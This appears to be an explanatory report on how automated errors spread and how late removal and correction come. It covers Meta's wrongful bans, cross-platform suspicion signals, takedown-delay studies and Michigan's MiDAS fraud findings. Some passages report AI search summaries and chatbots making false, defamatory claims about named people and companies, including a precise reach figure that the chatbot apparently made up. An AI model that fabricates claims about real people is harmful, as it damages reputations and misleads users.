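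CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a Maryland high-school student who lost her linked Facebook and Instagram accounts over such an accusation. Another young woman, who posted pictures of her dogs on Instagram, got her account back after the broadcaster contacted Meta, which told her family, "We got this wrong." Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* describes a great-grandmother who suspects that a photo of her with her first great-grandchild triggered her ban, though Meta never told her which post did.

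It is much less clear how many bans were wrong. Boston 25 News' *Back in Business* reports more than 60,000 signatures on a petition, and the Massachusetts attorney general's office confirmed a rise in complaints about lockouts. But anyone can sign a petition, hacking can also lock people out, and some people who broke the rules will deny it. The Oversight Board calls the accounts of failed appeals anecdotal. The admitted error in Maryland is better evidence, but it shows only that one ban was wrong.

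Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that would allow up to 200 million wrongful removals. The figure doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, because it is a percentage of everything posted, most of which nobody would think of removing. It also covers only content, not accounts. Meta adds that false positives more than doubled for a very brief period in late 2025 because of a bug.

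Meta's services sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports during the same quarter. Restoring someone's account does not by itself withdraw a report that has already gone to NCMEC or the police. According to CBS News, an investigator testified at a trial in New Mexico that false claims from Meta's automated flagging were flooding investigators' offices.

Some commenters told the Oversight Board that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board answered that an appeal is not effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. As with copied flags, such an appeal would add another entry to the file without adding an independent judgment.

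### Signals between platforms

Lantern, a programme of the industry group Tech Coalition, lets companies tell one another about suspected child exploitation. They share "signals", which may be links, digital fingerprints of files, keywords or account details. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 31 member companies, including three financial institutions, and records 983,602 signals in 2025. Only 6,941 of these were account details, but they attach suspicion most directly to a person.

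Lantern's rules try to stop companies from copying one another's decisions. A company must check a signal by hand before uploading it, and a company that receives one must find a violation of its own policies before acting. The system does not ban anyone automatically. In its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which the Tech Coalition commissioned before the launch, the consultancy BSR warned that smaller companies might be unable to review every signal by hand. BSR also expected signals to lose their context when companies shared them. The receiving company can't see the conversation a phrase came from, so a harmless phrase may look sinister. BSR considered this more likely for grooming and sexual extortion than for abuse images, which have clearer definitions. It warned that several companies might wrongly shut out the same user.

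Meta shared details of a suspected extortion ring, and some of them matched accounts that the gaming platform Roblox and the chat service Discord had already removed. According to the Tech Coalition, this reinforced confidence in those earlier decisions. That is reasonable if the three companies had each found the abuse independently, but the match would add little if one of them had acted on another's tip. The Tech Coalition plans to collect more of these matches in 2026 to measure how far Lantern supports companies' own detection. The result will be hard to interpret unless companies also record where each suspicion began.

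Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Another member that finds a wrong signal can give feedback but must rely on the uploader to act. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025. Some removals follow a routine schedule for deleting old data, and the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each, so readers can't tell from the total how many signals were false.

The figures on enforcement are also incomplete. Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern (another page of the report gives 31,485), compared with 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Reporting is voluntary, and the Tech Coalition warns that changes from year to year partly reflect how companies keep count. There is no figure for actions that turned out to be wrong or that a company later reversed. It is therefore unknown how often a false flag on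 one platform causes someone to lose an account on another, which is the most important number for judging the risk. Measuring it would require following a sample of mistaken signals to every company that received them.

The benefits of sharing are better documented, at least in individual cases. Twitch, a video streaming service, shared signals that led Meta to a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys. He was a head coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and the police arrested him. In another case, signals from Meta helped the payments company Block find 18 accounts connected with suspected sales of abuse material. Without those signals, the payments would have looked like ordinary transfers. BSR also favours sharing because offenders tend to move to smaller platforms, which are the least able to find them alone.

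The case for sharing information between platforms is even stronger for images. NCMEC has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. More than half of the images that platforms reported in 2025 were repeats, and a platform that recognises a known file can stop it from reappearing without making another person look at it. Although the Oversight Board has criticised Meta's appeals, it wants platforms to set up a similar exchange of information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.

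The evidence for sharing fingerprints of carefully reviewed images is clearer than the evidence for sharing suspicions about people. A fingerprint of a confirmed abuse image means the same thing on every platform. Flagging an account for grooming depends on a judgement about a conversation, and the next company may not be able to repeat that judgement.

### False claims about people in AI answers

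A chatbot or search summary can make a false claim about a named person without anyone sending it a record. It may restate a claim from a web page, or produce one that appears in no source. It may also mix up people or companies, much as TransUnion's software did. If a user posts the answer online, another search tool may cite the post. The original system might even retrieve the post and treat it as outside support for its own mistake.

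Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, associated two publishing companies with scams and subscription traps. According to an article from The Decoder that SoylentNews reposted, a court in Munich found that the software had confused them with other companies that really were dubious, and had made connections that none of the linked pages contained. The links may have made the harm worse, since readers could easily take them as support for the claim.

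Google argued that users could check the links. *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that the court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The court reasoned that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check every answer (Semafor, *German court rules on Google AI liability*). The order is a temporary injunction, and Google is contesting it (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It also binds only Google, so if another company's chatbot made the same mistake, the publishers would have to start again with that company.

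In the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over a long list of false statements by its AI, including that he has a criminal record and an ex-wife. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. The ruling is modest because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether the alleged facts are conceivable, according to *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Google does not claim that the statements were true.

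Starbuck alleges that at least two people approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI. He also alleges that the statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI itself. Google replied that he can't call its AI unreliable and then rely on it for this figure. The judge let the allegation stand because she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour, but she did not rule on whether it was true. The figure is almost useless as evidence of reach, because a chatbot can easily make up a precise number. A credible count would have to come from Google's logs of its systems' output to users.

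## Why removal and correction usually come late

Stopping harm sooner would reduce much of the damage described so far. On a platform, someone has to notice a harmful post, decide whether it breaks a rule or a law, and act on that decision. The takedown delay covers all three steps, and its effect depends on the post's half-life.

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. A four-hour delay is ten half-lives on Twitter but about a fiftieth of one on YouTube.

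A correction goes through the same steps as a removal, and then it still has to reach the people who saw the original post. Readers who saw a false post in its first hour may never come back to it, so a note attached the next day mostly reaches people who first see the post after that.

### Where the time goes

Acting is normally the shortest step, since deleting a post takes a moment once someone has ordered it. Deciding can also be fast. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimate that each moderator at the large platforms handles 600 to 800 claims a day, or one every 36 to 48 seconds in an eight-hour shift.

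Illegal content seems to spend most of its time online before anyone flags it. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* that most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between a notice and their response in 2024. When they measured the whole time from publication to removal, they found averages of days to months. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of figures cover different decisions.

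According to *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023), platforms can use digital fingerprints and similar tools to block known harmful material before publication, but human reviewers often see new or ambiguous posts only afterwards, for example because users complain or a post has become popular. If reviewers wait until a post has 10,000 views, even immediate removal cannot prevent those views.

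### What a late removal still saves

Schneider and Rizoiu work out how much of a cascade a late removal prevents. Let d be the number of direct offspring (further harmful posts that a post causes directly) that appear before the platform removes it. Without removal, the expected total is 1 / (1 − n\*), by the formula for cascade size. If removal limits every post to d direct offspring, the total is 1 / (1 − d). The share saved is then

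1 − (1 − n\*) / (1 − d) = (n\* − d) / (1 − d)

Suppose removal comes after eight-ninths of the direct offspring have appeared. If n\* is 0.9, then d is 0.8, and the expected total falls by 50 per cent, from 10 posts to 5. If n\* is 0.5, then d is about 0.44, and the total falls by only 10 per cent, from 2 posts to 1.8. Equally late removal is much more effective for the more viral post because most of its cascade comes from later generations, and each of them shrinks.

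Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that platforms should direct human flaggers towards content with an n\* above 0.8. This is sensible if platforms can estimate n\* soon after a post appears, when they have little data.

They describe the result as the share of harmful offspring avoided, but the totals in their formula include the original post, which removal can't prevent. If the original post is left out, the shares in the two examples rise to 56 and 20 per cent.

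A bigger problem is the assumption that the platform removes every harmful offspring on the same schedule as the original. If it removes only the original, the offspring that have already appeared, 0.8 on average, each start a full cascade averaging 10 posts. The expected total is then 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, and the saving drops from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. If each post, including the original, has an even chance of removal on schedule, the expected total is about 6.7 and the saving is a third.

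*The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* found that Facebook removed some antivaccine content during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that overall engagement with such content didn't fall. This was likely because Facebook's design let groups boost one another's content and repost what the company had deleted, according to CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it*.

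Speed matters even more when n\* is above 1, though the formula gives no percentage there. Suppose a post has an n\* of 1.5, but it and all its copies come down after an average of 0.9 direct offspring each. The cascade then shrinks to an expected total of ten posts.

Schneider and Rizoiu applied their formula to tweets from the second half of 2022. For a typical discussion under the hashtag #climatescam, with an n\* of 0.75 and a half-life of about 7.5 minutes, they estimate that removal after 24 hours would still save 29 per cent. For #americafirst, with an n\* of 0.44 and a half-life of about 14 minutes, the figure is 13 per cent.

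Schneider and Rizoiu's relatively hopeful result, that removing a post after 24 hours could still reduce harm, depends heavily on the long tail of the curve they use for reactions. On that curve, about 14 per cent of the direct reactions to a #climatescam post are still to come after 24 hours. If the rate of reactions instead halved every 7.5 minutes, practically none would arrive after a day, which is more than 190 half-lives. Schneider and Rizoiu also estimated the curve from all posts in each discussion and assumed that harmful ones spread in the same way as harmless ones.

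### How long illegal content stays up

Truong and colleagues took their delays from a public EU database in which platforms explain their moderation decisions. They used records from 2024 for content that the platforms had explicitly classified as illegal. They left out X because its data looked suspicious. Where Schneider and Rizoiu give a half-life for the platform, the two can be compared:

| Platform | Average takedown delay | Half-life of a post | Delay in half-lives |
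|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days | – | – |
| Facebook | 31 days | 105 minutes | about 425 |
| Instagram | 87 days | 20 hours | about 104 |
| Snapchat | 136 days | – | – |
| YouTube | 286 days | 8.8 days | about 33 |

The averages come from fitted curves that give little weight to the longest delays, so Truong and colleagues consider them optimistic. The data also leave out anything the platforms never removed.

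The ranking is a limited guide to how quickly each platform acts, because about 92 per cent of the YouTube records concern copyright, where the average delay was 276 days. For hate speech, YouTube took 12 days on average and TikTok took 10. Searching an archive for old copyright violations also raises a company's average without making it slower to act on new posts. The audit doesn't cover decisions that cite a platform's own terms instead of the law, which make up more than 99 per cent of all decisions in the database.

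To estimate the effect of these delays, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts, based on real Twitter users and who followed whom. Simulated users posted, read their feeds and reshared posts, while the platform removed each illegal post with a constant probability per unit of time. The researchers varied that probability and compared each result with a network without removal.

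When removal took less than nine hours on average, it eliminated about 95 to 100 per cent of the illegal content and of people's exposure to it. When it took a day on average, it cut the number of users who saw any illegal content by only about 60 per cent. Beyond 46 days, it made almost no difference to the amount of illegal content circulating. Removals on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube came too late to make much difference to that amount, and those on Facebook were almost too late.

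That conclusion is less certain for YouTube than for Facebook, because the simulation's users behave like Twitter users, and a YouTube video keeps drawing viewers for much longer than a tweet. The model also leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow. Like the formula, it overstates the effect of moderation in one respect, because removing a post deletes it from every feed at once. It also assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones. If they are more appealing, Truong and colleagues note, delay may do more damage than the simulation shows.

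### How much engagement removal prevents

Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, studied posts on Facebook and proposed a measure called *prevented dissemination*. It compares the engagement a post had when it disappeared with the total a statistical model predicts it would eventually have had. If the model predicts 1,000 likes, comments and shares, and the post disappears after 730, removal has prevented 27 per cent of the predicted engagement.

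Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* describes a study of 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian between 17 June and 1 August 2023. The researchers checked the English pages every six hours and the others every two. About 16,000 posts disappeared, and the removals prevented only 24 to 30 per cent of those posts' predicted engagement. Posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement, and 83.5 per cent of engagement came within 48 hours, though a fairly large share still came later.

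The study did not establish why each post disappeared. Edelson told the university that most were "a variety of spam", so the figures may not hold for threats or false rumours. They also cover only posts that came down. If all rule-breaking posts were equally popular and Facebook removed only half of them, preventing 27 per cent of the engagement with each one removed, it would prevent 13.5 per cent of the engagement with rule-breaking posts overall.

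Engagement was also very uneven. The top 1 per cent of English posts drew 58 per cent of it, so removing those posts immediately would have prevented more engagement than removing all the others just as quickly. Edelson and colleagues suggest that moderators could use predicted engagement to decide what to review first. A platform that did this well could prevent much more engagement with the same staff and average delay.

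Goldstein and colleagues had already found something similar on the Facebook pages of 2,551 American news sources. In the weeks before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, posts that disappeared had stayed up for a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented about 21 per cent of predicted engagement. On 12 January, Facebook began to remove older posts. These 1,416 removals prevented less than 1 per cent of predicted engagement because hardly anyone was still reacting to the posts, although a report that only counted removals would have made them look like a success.

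The researchers checked for posts once a day, so they could miss one that appeared and disappeared within 24 hours. Some of the fastest removals are therefore missing from the data, and the true saving may have been higher. The researchers also couldn't tell whether Facebook had removed a post or the publisher had deleted it.

### Why the studies give different figures

The three main results look inconsistent partly because they measure different things:

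| Study | What it counts | Evidence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Expected harmful posts in a cascade | Model fitted to Twitter discussions | 13 to 29% if removal comes at 24 hours |
| Truong and colleagues | Users who see any illegal content | Simulated network | About 60% if removal takes a day on average |
| Edelson and colleagues | Reactions to the posts that came down | Real posts on Facebook | 24 to 30% at the delays that occurred |

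Schneider and Rizoiu also define "a day" differently from the simulation. They assume that each post stays up for exactly 24 hours. In the simulation, illegal posts stay up for 24 hours on average, so about 63 per cent disappear sooner and some last less than an hour. Those early removals prevent a great deal of exposure.

The figures for Facebook's delay differ even more, from a median of 21 hours in one study to a mean of 31 days in another. A few very old posts can raise a mean without moving the median. Goldstein and colleagues also looked at news pages and included posts that publishers deleted themselves, whereas Truong and colleagues looked only at content that Facebook had called illegal. Edelson and colleagues watched for about six weeks, so they couldn't have seen a removal six months later.

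None of the three studies measures harm directly. A person can believe a false post without reacting to it, and a comment saying "this is fake" counts as engagement. But their results agree that removing a post after most of its audience has seen it prevents far less than the number of removals suggests.

### Deadlines in European law

Schneider and Rizoiu mistakenly state that EU law requires platforms to remove flagged content within 24 hours. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets no general 24-hour deadline. As Truong and colleagues explain, Article 6(1) calls for platforms to remove illegal content or disable access to it "expeditiously", and Article 16(6) requires them to handle notices "in a timely manner". The formula works for any delay, so the error doesn't affect the calculations, but the 24-hour deadline they test isn't one that the law sets.

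The mistake may come from a voluntary code on illegal hate speech. Companies that sign it promise to do their best to review most hate speech notices within 24 hours, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. A company can review a post, leave it up and still keep this promise.

The EU's revised hate speech code has some force. The European Commission's *First results published under revised code* lists 12 signatories, seven of which are very large services that must undergo independent annual audits of their compliance. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark when it judges whether those seven have met their duties under the Digital Services Act. Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* reports that most platforms reviewed a majority of notices within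 24 hours in the 2025 monitoring exercise. But platforms disputed many of the reported cases or classified them as errors, partly because the monitoring bodies had misused the reporting channels.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) and Austria's Communication Platforms Act gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days to remove other illegal content. France's parliament passed a 24-hour rule in the Loi Avia, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in June 2020. The Digital Services Act later replaced the fixed national deadlines with more flexible wording.

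Removal deadlines like the 48-hour limit for intimate deepfakes in the United States, which CBS News describes, start when someone reports the content, so they can't shorten the time before that. If a post stays up for 30 days before anyone reports it and one more day afterwards, a law that halves the response time reduces the total from 31 days to 30.5.

### Whether speed causes wrongful removals

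The main objection to removal deadlines is that they encourage platforms to delete lawful posts. Moderators have less time to check the facts or the law of the country concerned, and a platform usually risks a fine only for leaving something up. Suppose a platform expects to lose €50 for each illegal post it leaves up too long and €1 for each legal post it removes. It will save money by removing any post with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being illegal. Fines may apply only to systematic failures, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it.

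The French Constitutional Council held that it is often not obvious whether content is unlawful, and that this is for the competent authorities to assess. The Loi Avia's deadline didn't give platforms time to wait for a judge to decide.

Evidence that deadlines have this effect is harder to find. Truong and colleagues use data from a policy report on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in the summer of 2023. In Germany, which had a deadline at the time, 99.7 per cent of the missing Facebook comments and 98.9 per cent of the missing YouTube comments were legal. The shares in France and Sweden ranged from 87.5 to 94.6 per cent.

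The German figures are consistent with a deadline causing excessive deletion, but they don't show that it did. Some users delete their own comments, and platforms and page owners remove spam and insults that are legal but break a platform's rules. To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would need to know who deleted each comment and why, ideally with data from before and after the law took effect.

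Platforms can also save time by using software to find violations, but the software can make mistakes. In January 2025, Meta said it would rely less on automated scanning because it had caused "too many mistakes". EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta then removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. These figures alone don't show how much of the drop came from fewer mistaken removals.

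Truong and colleagues suggest removing obvious cases at once and making doubtful ones less visible until someone has reviewed them properly. That slows the growth of d without requiring a final decision, but it also limits the reach of lawful posts. If such a post has a half-life of 105 minutes, even one day of reduced visibility may deprive its author of most of the audience, and restoring full visibility afterwards won't bring those readers back.

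### When user reports fail

Harmful posts may stay up even after someone reports them, as a case from autumn 2026 shows. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, describes Facebook accounts that posted AI-generated videos of older coaches touching young female athletes inappropriately. Her team at the news site Futurism used an ordinary personal account to report ten of these pages. According to Taylor, in *Meta left AI videos of athlete abuse up after user reports*, Facebook replied a week later that eight of them did not violate its standards. The other two had disappeared, and the team couldn't find out why.

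The journalists then sent the list to Meta directly, and the company removed the remaining pages. Facebook also sent new notifications that reversed several of its earlier findings. Meta acknowledged mistakes but maintained that it moderated proactively. Users' reports had already alerted Meta to the pages, and it could clearly remove them once it wanted to. It failed at deciding whether to do so, taking a week (about 96 half-lives of a Facebook post) and still reaching the wrong decision.

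Ten pages are too few to show how often Meta rejects valid reports, and journalists have reason to write about failures. But other articles describe similar failures. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* describes a doctored interview that ridiculed a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. Meta automatically closed both a user's report and the appeal, and removed the video only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that Meta had removed about half of a group of illegal ads by 1 September, and removed the rest after a campaign group shared its findings.

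A deadline would not have helped with the athlete videos if Facebook had made the same wrong decision sooner. Removing individual pages also did little about their replacements. Harrison Dupré said that similar pages appeared every day, and Facebook kept recommending them to her after deleting the ones she reported.

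## What makes the damage hard to undo, and how that grows with reach

Deleting a harmful page or switching off a faulty program stops further harm from that source, but people already affected may stay worse off. A bank can refund a wrongful charge the same day, but a family that loses its home over a false debt may get the money back years later and still not get the home. How much damage remains depends on what happened before the correction, and that depends partly on how many people the error reached.

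### Copies and trained models

A platform can delete a file from its own servers but not from a viewer's phone. If each viewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of saving it, the chance that a copy survives is about 10 per cent with ten viewers, 63 per cent with a hundred, and practically certain with a thousand. More viewers after that hardly change the chance, but they add to the number of copies someone would have to find. Whether the file reappears then depends on the people who hold those copies. Wrong records about people persist in a similar way, because any organisation that missed the correction can send the error out again.

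A language model can also absorb an item from its training data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time, so there is usually no single place where an engineer could delete the item. The surest way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, which is slow and expensive for a large model. "Machine unlearning" refers to cheaper methods that alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the item.

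Unlearning methods may hide knowledge without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models kept about 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. That rose to 83 per cent after the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Unlearning had changed many weights so slightly that rounding cancelled the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place turns both into 0.5.

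Keeping harmful material out of the training data seems to work better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts about dangerous biology. The resulting models resisted much more retraining on such texts than models given safeguards only after training. But a developer can filter out only what it already knows to be harmful, which rarely includes a false claim about a private person.

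A model becomes harder to repair as more developers download it or build on it, because each of their versions needs its own repair. More users don't automatically make repair harder, since retraining a model takes the same work whether ten people use it or ten million.

### Beliefs after a correction

People can also keep using information they know to be false. In a typical experiment, participants read that a warehouse fire started near a cupboard full of paint, then read that the cupboard was empty. Many still mention paint when they explain why the fire was so fierce. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

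Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that misinformation keeps some influence after a correction, but they differ on how much. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) put the remaining influence at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is large. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05 in size, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two drew on different sets of experiments, which may explain some of the gap. By the second estimate, a correction removes nearly all of the false belief in people who read it.

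Many people who believe a false message never read the correction. Suppose a false alert convinces 100,000 people, and the correction reaches 40,000 of them and persuades half. Of the 80,000 who still believe the alert, 60,000 never saw the correction. In this example, reaching more of the original audience matters more than wording the correction well.

### Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

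A feed can have lasting effects without convincing anyone of a falsehood. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

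The ranked feed showed more conservative posts, more political activists and fewer news organisations. Participants who moved to it from the time-ordered feed became somewhat more conservative in their views on policy and current events. Those who moved the other way did not become less so:

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of political views (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
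| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on dislike of the other side. A shift in political opinion isn't a harm in itself, but if the effects of a ranked feed can outlast exposure to it, the effects of harmful content might too.

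The numerical asymmetry is real. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the groups differ, since the second group might have been too small to show an effect. But here the second group was about three times as large, with 3,759 people against 1,206. Its estimate on the index, 0.017 (P = 0.453), implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, and a complete reversal would have been about −0.12, far outside that range.

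Switching the ranked feed on changed opinions and switching it off did not, but it is less certain that this asymmetry shows irreversibility, because the experiment tested each switch on a different group. Participants who started with the time-ordered feed had chosen it, while the ranked feed was X's default, so the two groups may respond differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for differences in age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. A direct test would move users of the time-ordered feed to the ranked one and later return half of them.

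There is some evidence of how the effect could last. Participants who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and users still follow the accounts they added after the ranking stops. Even in time order, their feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If this is the main reason the effect lasts, it is easier to reverse than it looks, because users can unfollow accounts. But they may not want to, since they chose those accounts themselves, even if they found them through the algorithm.

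The result also changes how to interpret the 2020 experiment that replaced ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones and found no political effect. That experiment tested only the effect of turning ranking off, so it can't rule out an effect from people's first exposure to ranking.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Restoring an old feed is easy compared with undoing a foreclosure or the harm from an untreated illness, and no payment can bring back someone who has died. Michigan could refund only some of the losses caused by MiDAS, the system that wrongly accused its unemployment claimants of fraud.

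Michigan introduced MiDAS in October 2013. According to Malik and colleagues, it replaced an old mainframe and 400 employees who had reviewed claims. The program compared claimants' reports with information from employers and other sources. It could treat a mismatch as fraud and impose a penalty without anyone considering the claimant's explanation (Gerdes, 2016, *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*). The penalty could be four times the overpayment, which turned a $6,000 overpayment into a $30,000 debt.

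Many of the mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency averaged them over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned $500 in every week, including the weeks when she claimed benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives averaging as a reason for 72 per cent of the reversals in one part of its review. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another fault, in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information.

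The 93 per cent in that headline comes from an early review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The agency's director was still citing the figure in December 2023 (Dale (2023) used it in a letter defending the agency's reforms). The complete review, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes, gave lower figures:

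| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals. Findings that involved an investigator were wrong less often, but their 44 per cent error rate suggests that automation wasn't the agency's only problem. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases.

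In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Blanche Jackson, for example, won her appeal against a fraud finding, but the state still told her that she owed $4,000, as Michigan Public (2016) reports. The 85 per cent is therefore an error rate for accusations of fraud, not for overpayments. Those errors still matter a great deal to the people accused, because the heavy penalties depended on a finding of fraud.

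The agency took tax refunds and garnished wages to collect these debts. Malik and colleagues report that it collected $56.9 million in 2015, that some people borrowed to pay, and that others lost their homes or went bankrupt. Bankruptcy often didn't erase these debts, because a court can exclude debts that arose from fraud. Shirley Horn, a lawyer whose paper appears in the same collection as Gerdes's, counted 752 actions that the agency filed in bankruptcy cases in eastern Michigan between May 2015 and September 2016. Of the 586 that had closed, 403 ended in settlements and 126 in default judgments, and the agency voluntarily dropped 11.

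The agency had stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, so most of that period came after the faulty process had ended. The 752 actions may not all have started with a finding by the computer alone. But they show how an old output can keep doing harm, because the agency turned it into a debt and then a court judgment. By the autumn of 2016, according to Horn, only one such case in Michigan had reached a full trial. The judge refused to treat the agency's finding as binding, partly because the agency had held no hearing and never identified the examiner.

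### How the appeals system became overloaded

Claimants could appeal, but many didn't know they needed to. Gerdes says the agency usually sent notices to online accounts, often long after people had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to check them. The state's auditor found that about 90 per cent of calls to the agency went unanswered during a period in 2014, according to a statement from the Michigan House Democrats.

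In 2013 the agency made about 163,000 decisions on issues other than how a claimant's job had ended. In 2014 it made about 423,000, although claims fell by 9 per cent. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to the state audit, the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them between October 2013 and March 2015.

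One person could take up many places in the queue. A memorandum in the same collection as Horn's paper describes a claimant called Barbara. After the judge had dealt with the first decision against her, both sides agreed that she had committed no fraud and owed nothing on the decisions that had passed the legal time limit. The judge still went through the remaining 19 decisions one by one. The memorandum suggests that a person reviewing her file would have combined them.

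A simple model shows what this does to the harm each person suffers. Suppose N people receive wrongful decisions at the same time, staff can correct c of them a month, and each person loses h for every month of waiting. The last person waits N/c months and the average person about half as long, so

total harm from waiting ≈ h × N² / (2c)

If staff can correct 1,000 decisions a month, 1,000 victims wait half a month on average. With the same staff, 26,000 victims wait an average of 13 months, so 26 times as many victims leads to 676 times as much total waiting.

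Each victim's monthly losses may also rise over time. Someone who loses one pay packet can perhaps borrow from a relative, but after a year without enough money they may have lost their home. Total harm grows with the square of the number of victims because the capacity for repair is fixed. If the agency hires staff in proportion to the number of victims, N/c stays the same and total harm grows only in proportion to that number.

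Michigan's experience supports the mechanism better than the exact formula. The backlog included appeals that had nothing to do with fraud, and nobody seems to have tracked how each claimant's losses grew with the wait. The backlog also understates how many people needed help. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, but no one had appealed in the other 62,784. If everyone had appealed, judges would have faced nearly 14 times as many of these cases.

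### How long the repair took

The repair took much longer than the fault had lasted:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS begins work |
| August 2015 | The agency stops automatic fraud findings |
| February 2017 | The agency settles a federal lawsuit and commits itself to the reforms |
| August 2017 | The agency completes its review and is refunding more than $20.8 million |
| October 2022 | The state agrees to pay $20 million in a class action, *Bauserman* |
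| January 2024 | A judge gives the settlement final approval |
| August 2024 | Deadline for 377 potential members of the class to return a signed form |

Michigan's unemployment system made automatic fraud findings for 22 months, and nine years later some claimants still had paperwork to complete before they could receive anything. The class action over those findings, *Bauserman*, reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. The court's 2019 decision reduced the number of people who could receive money, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

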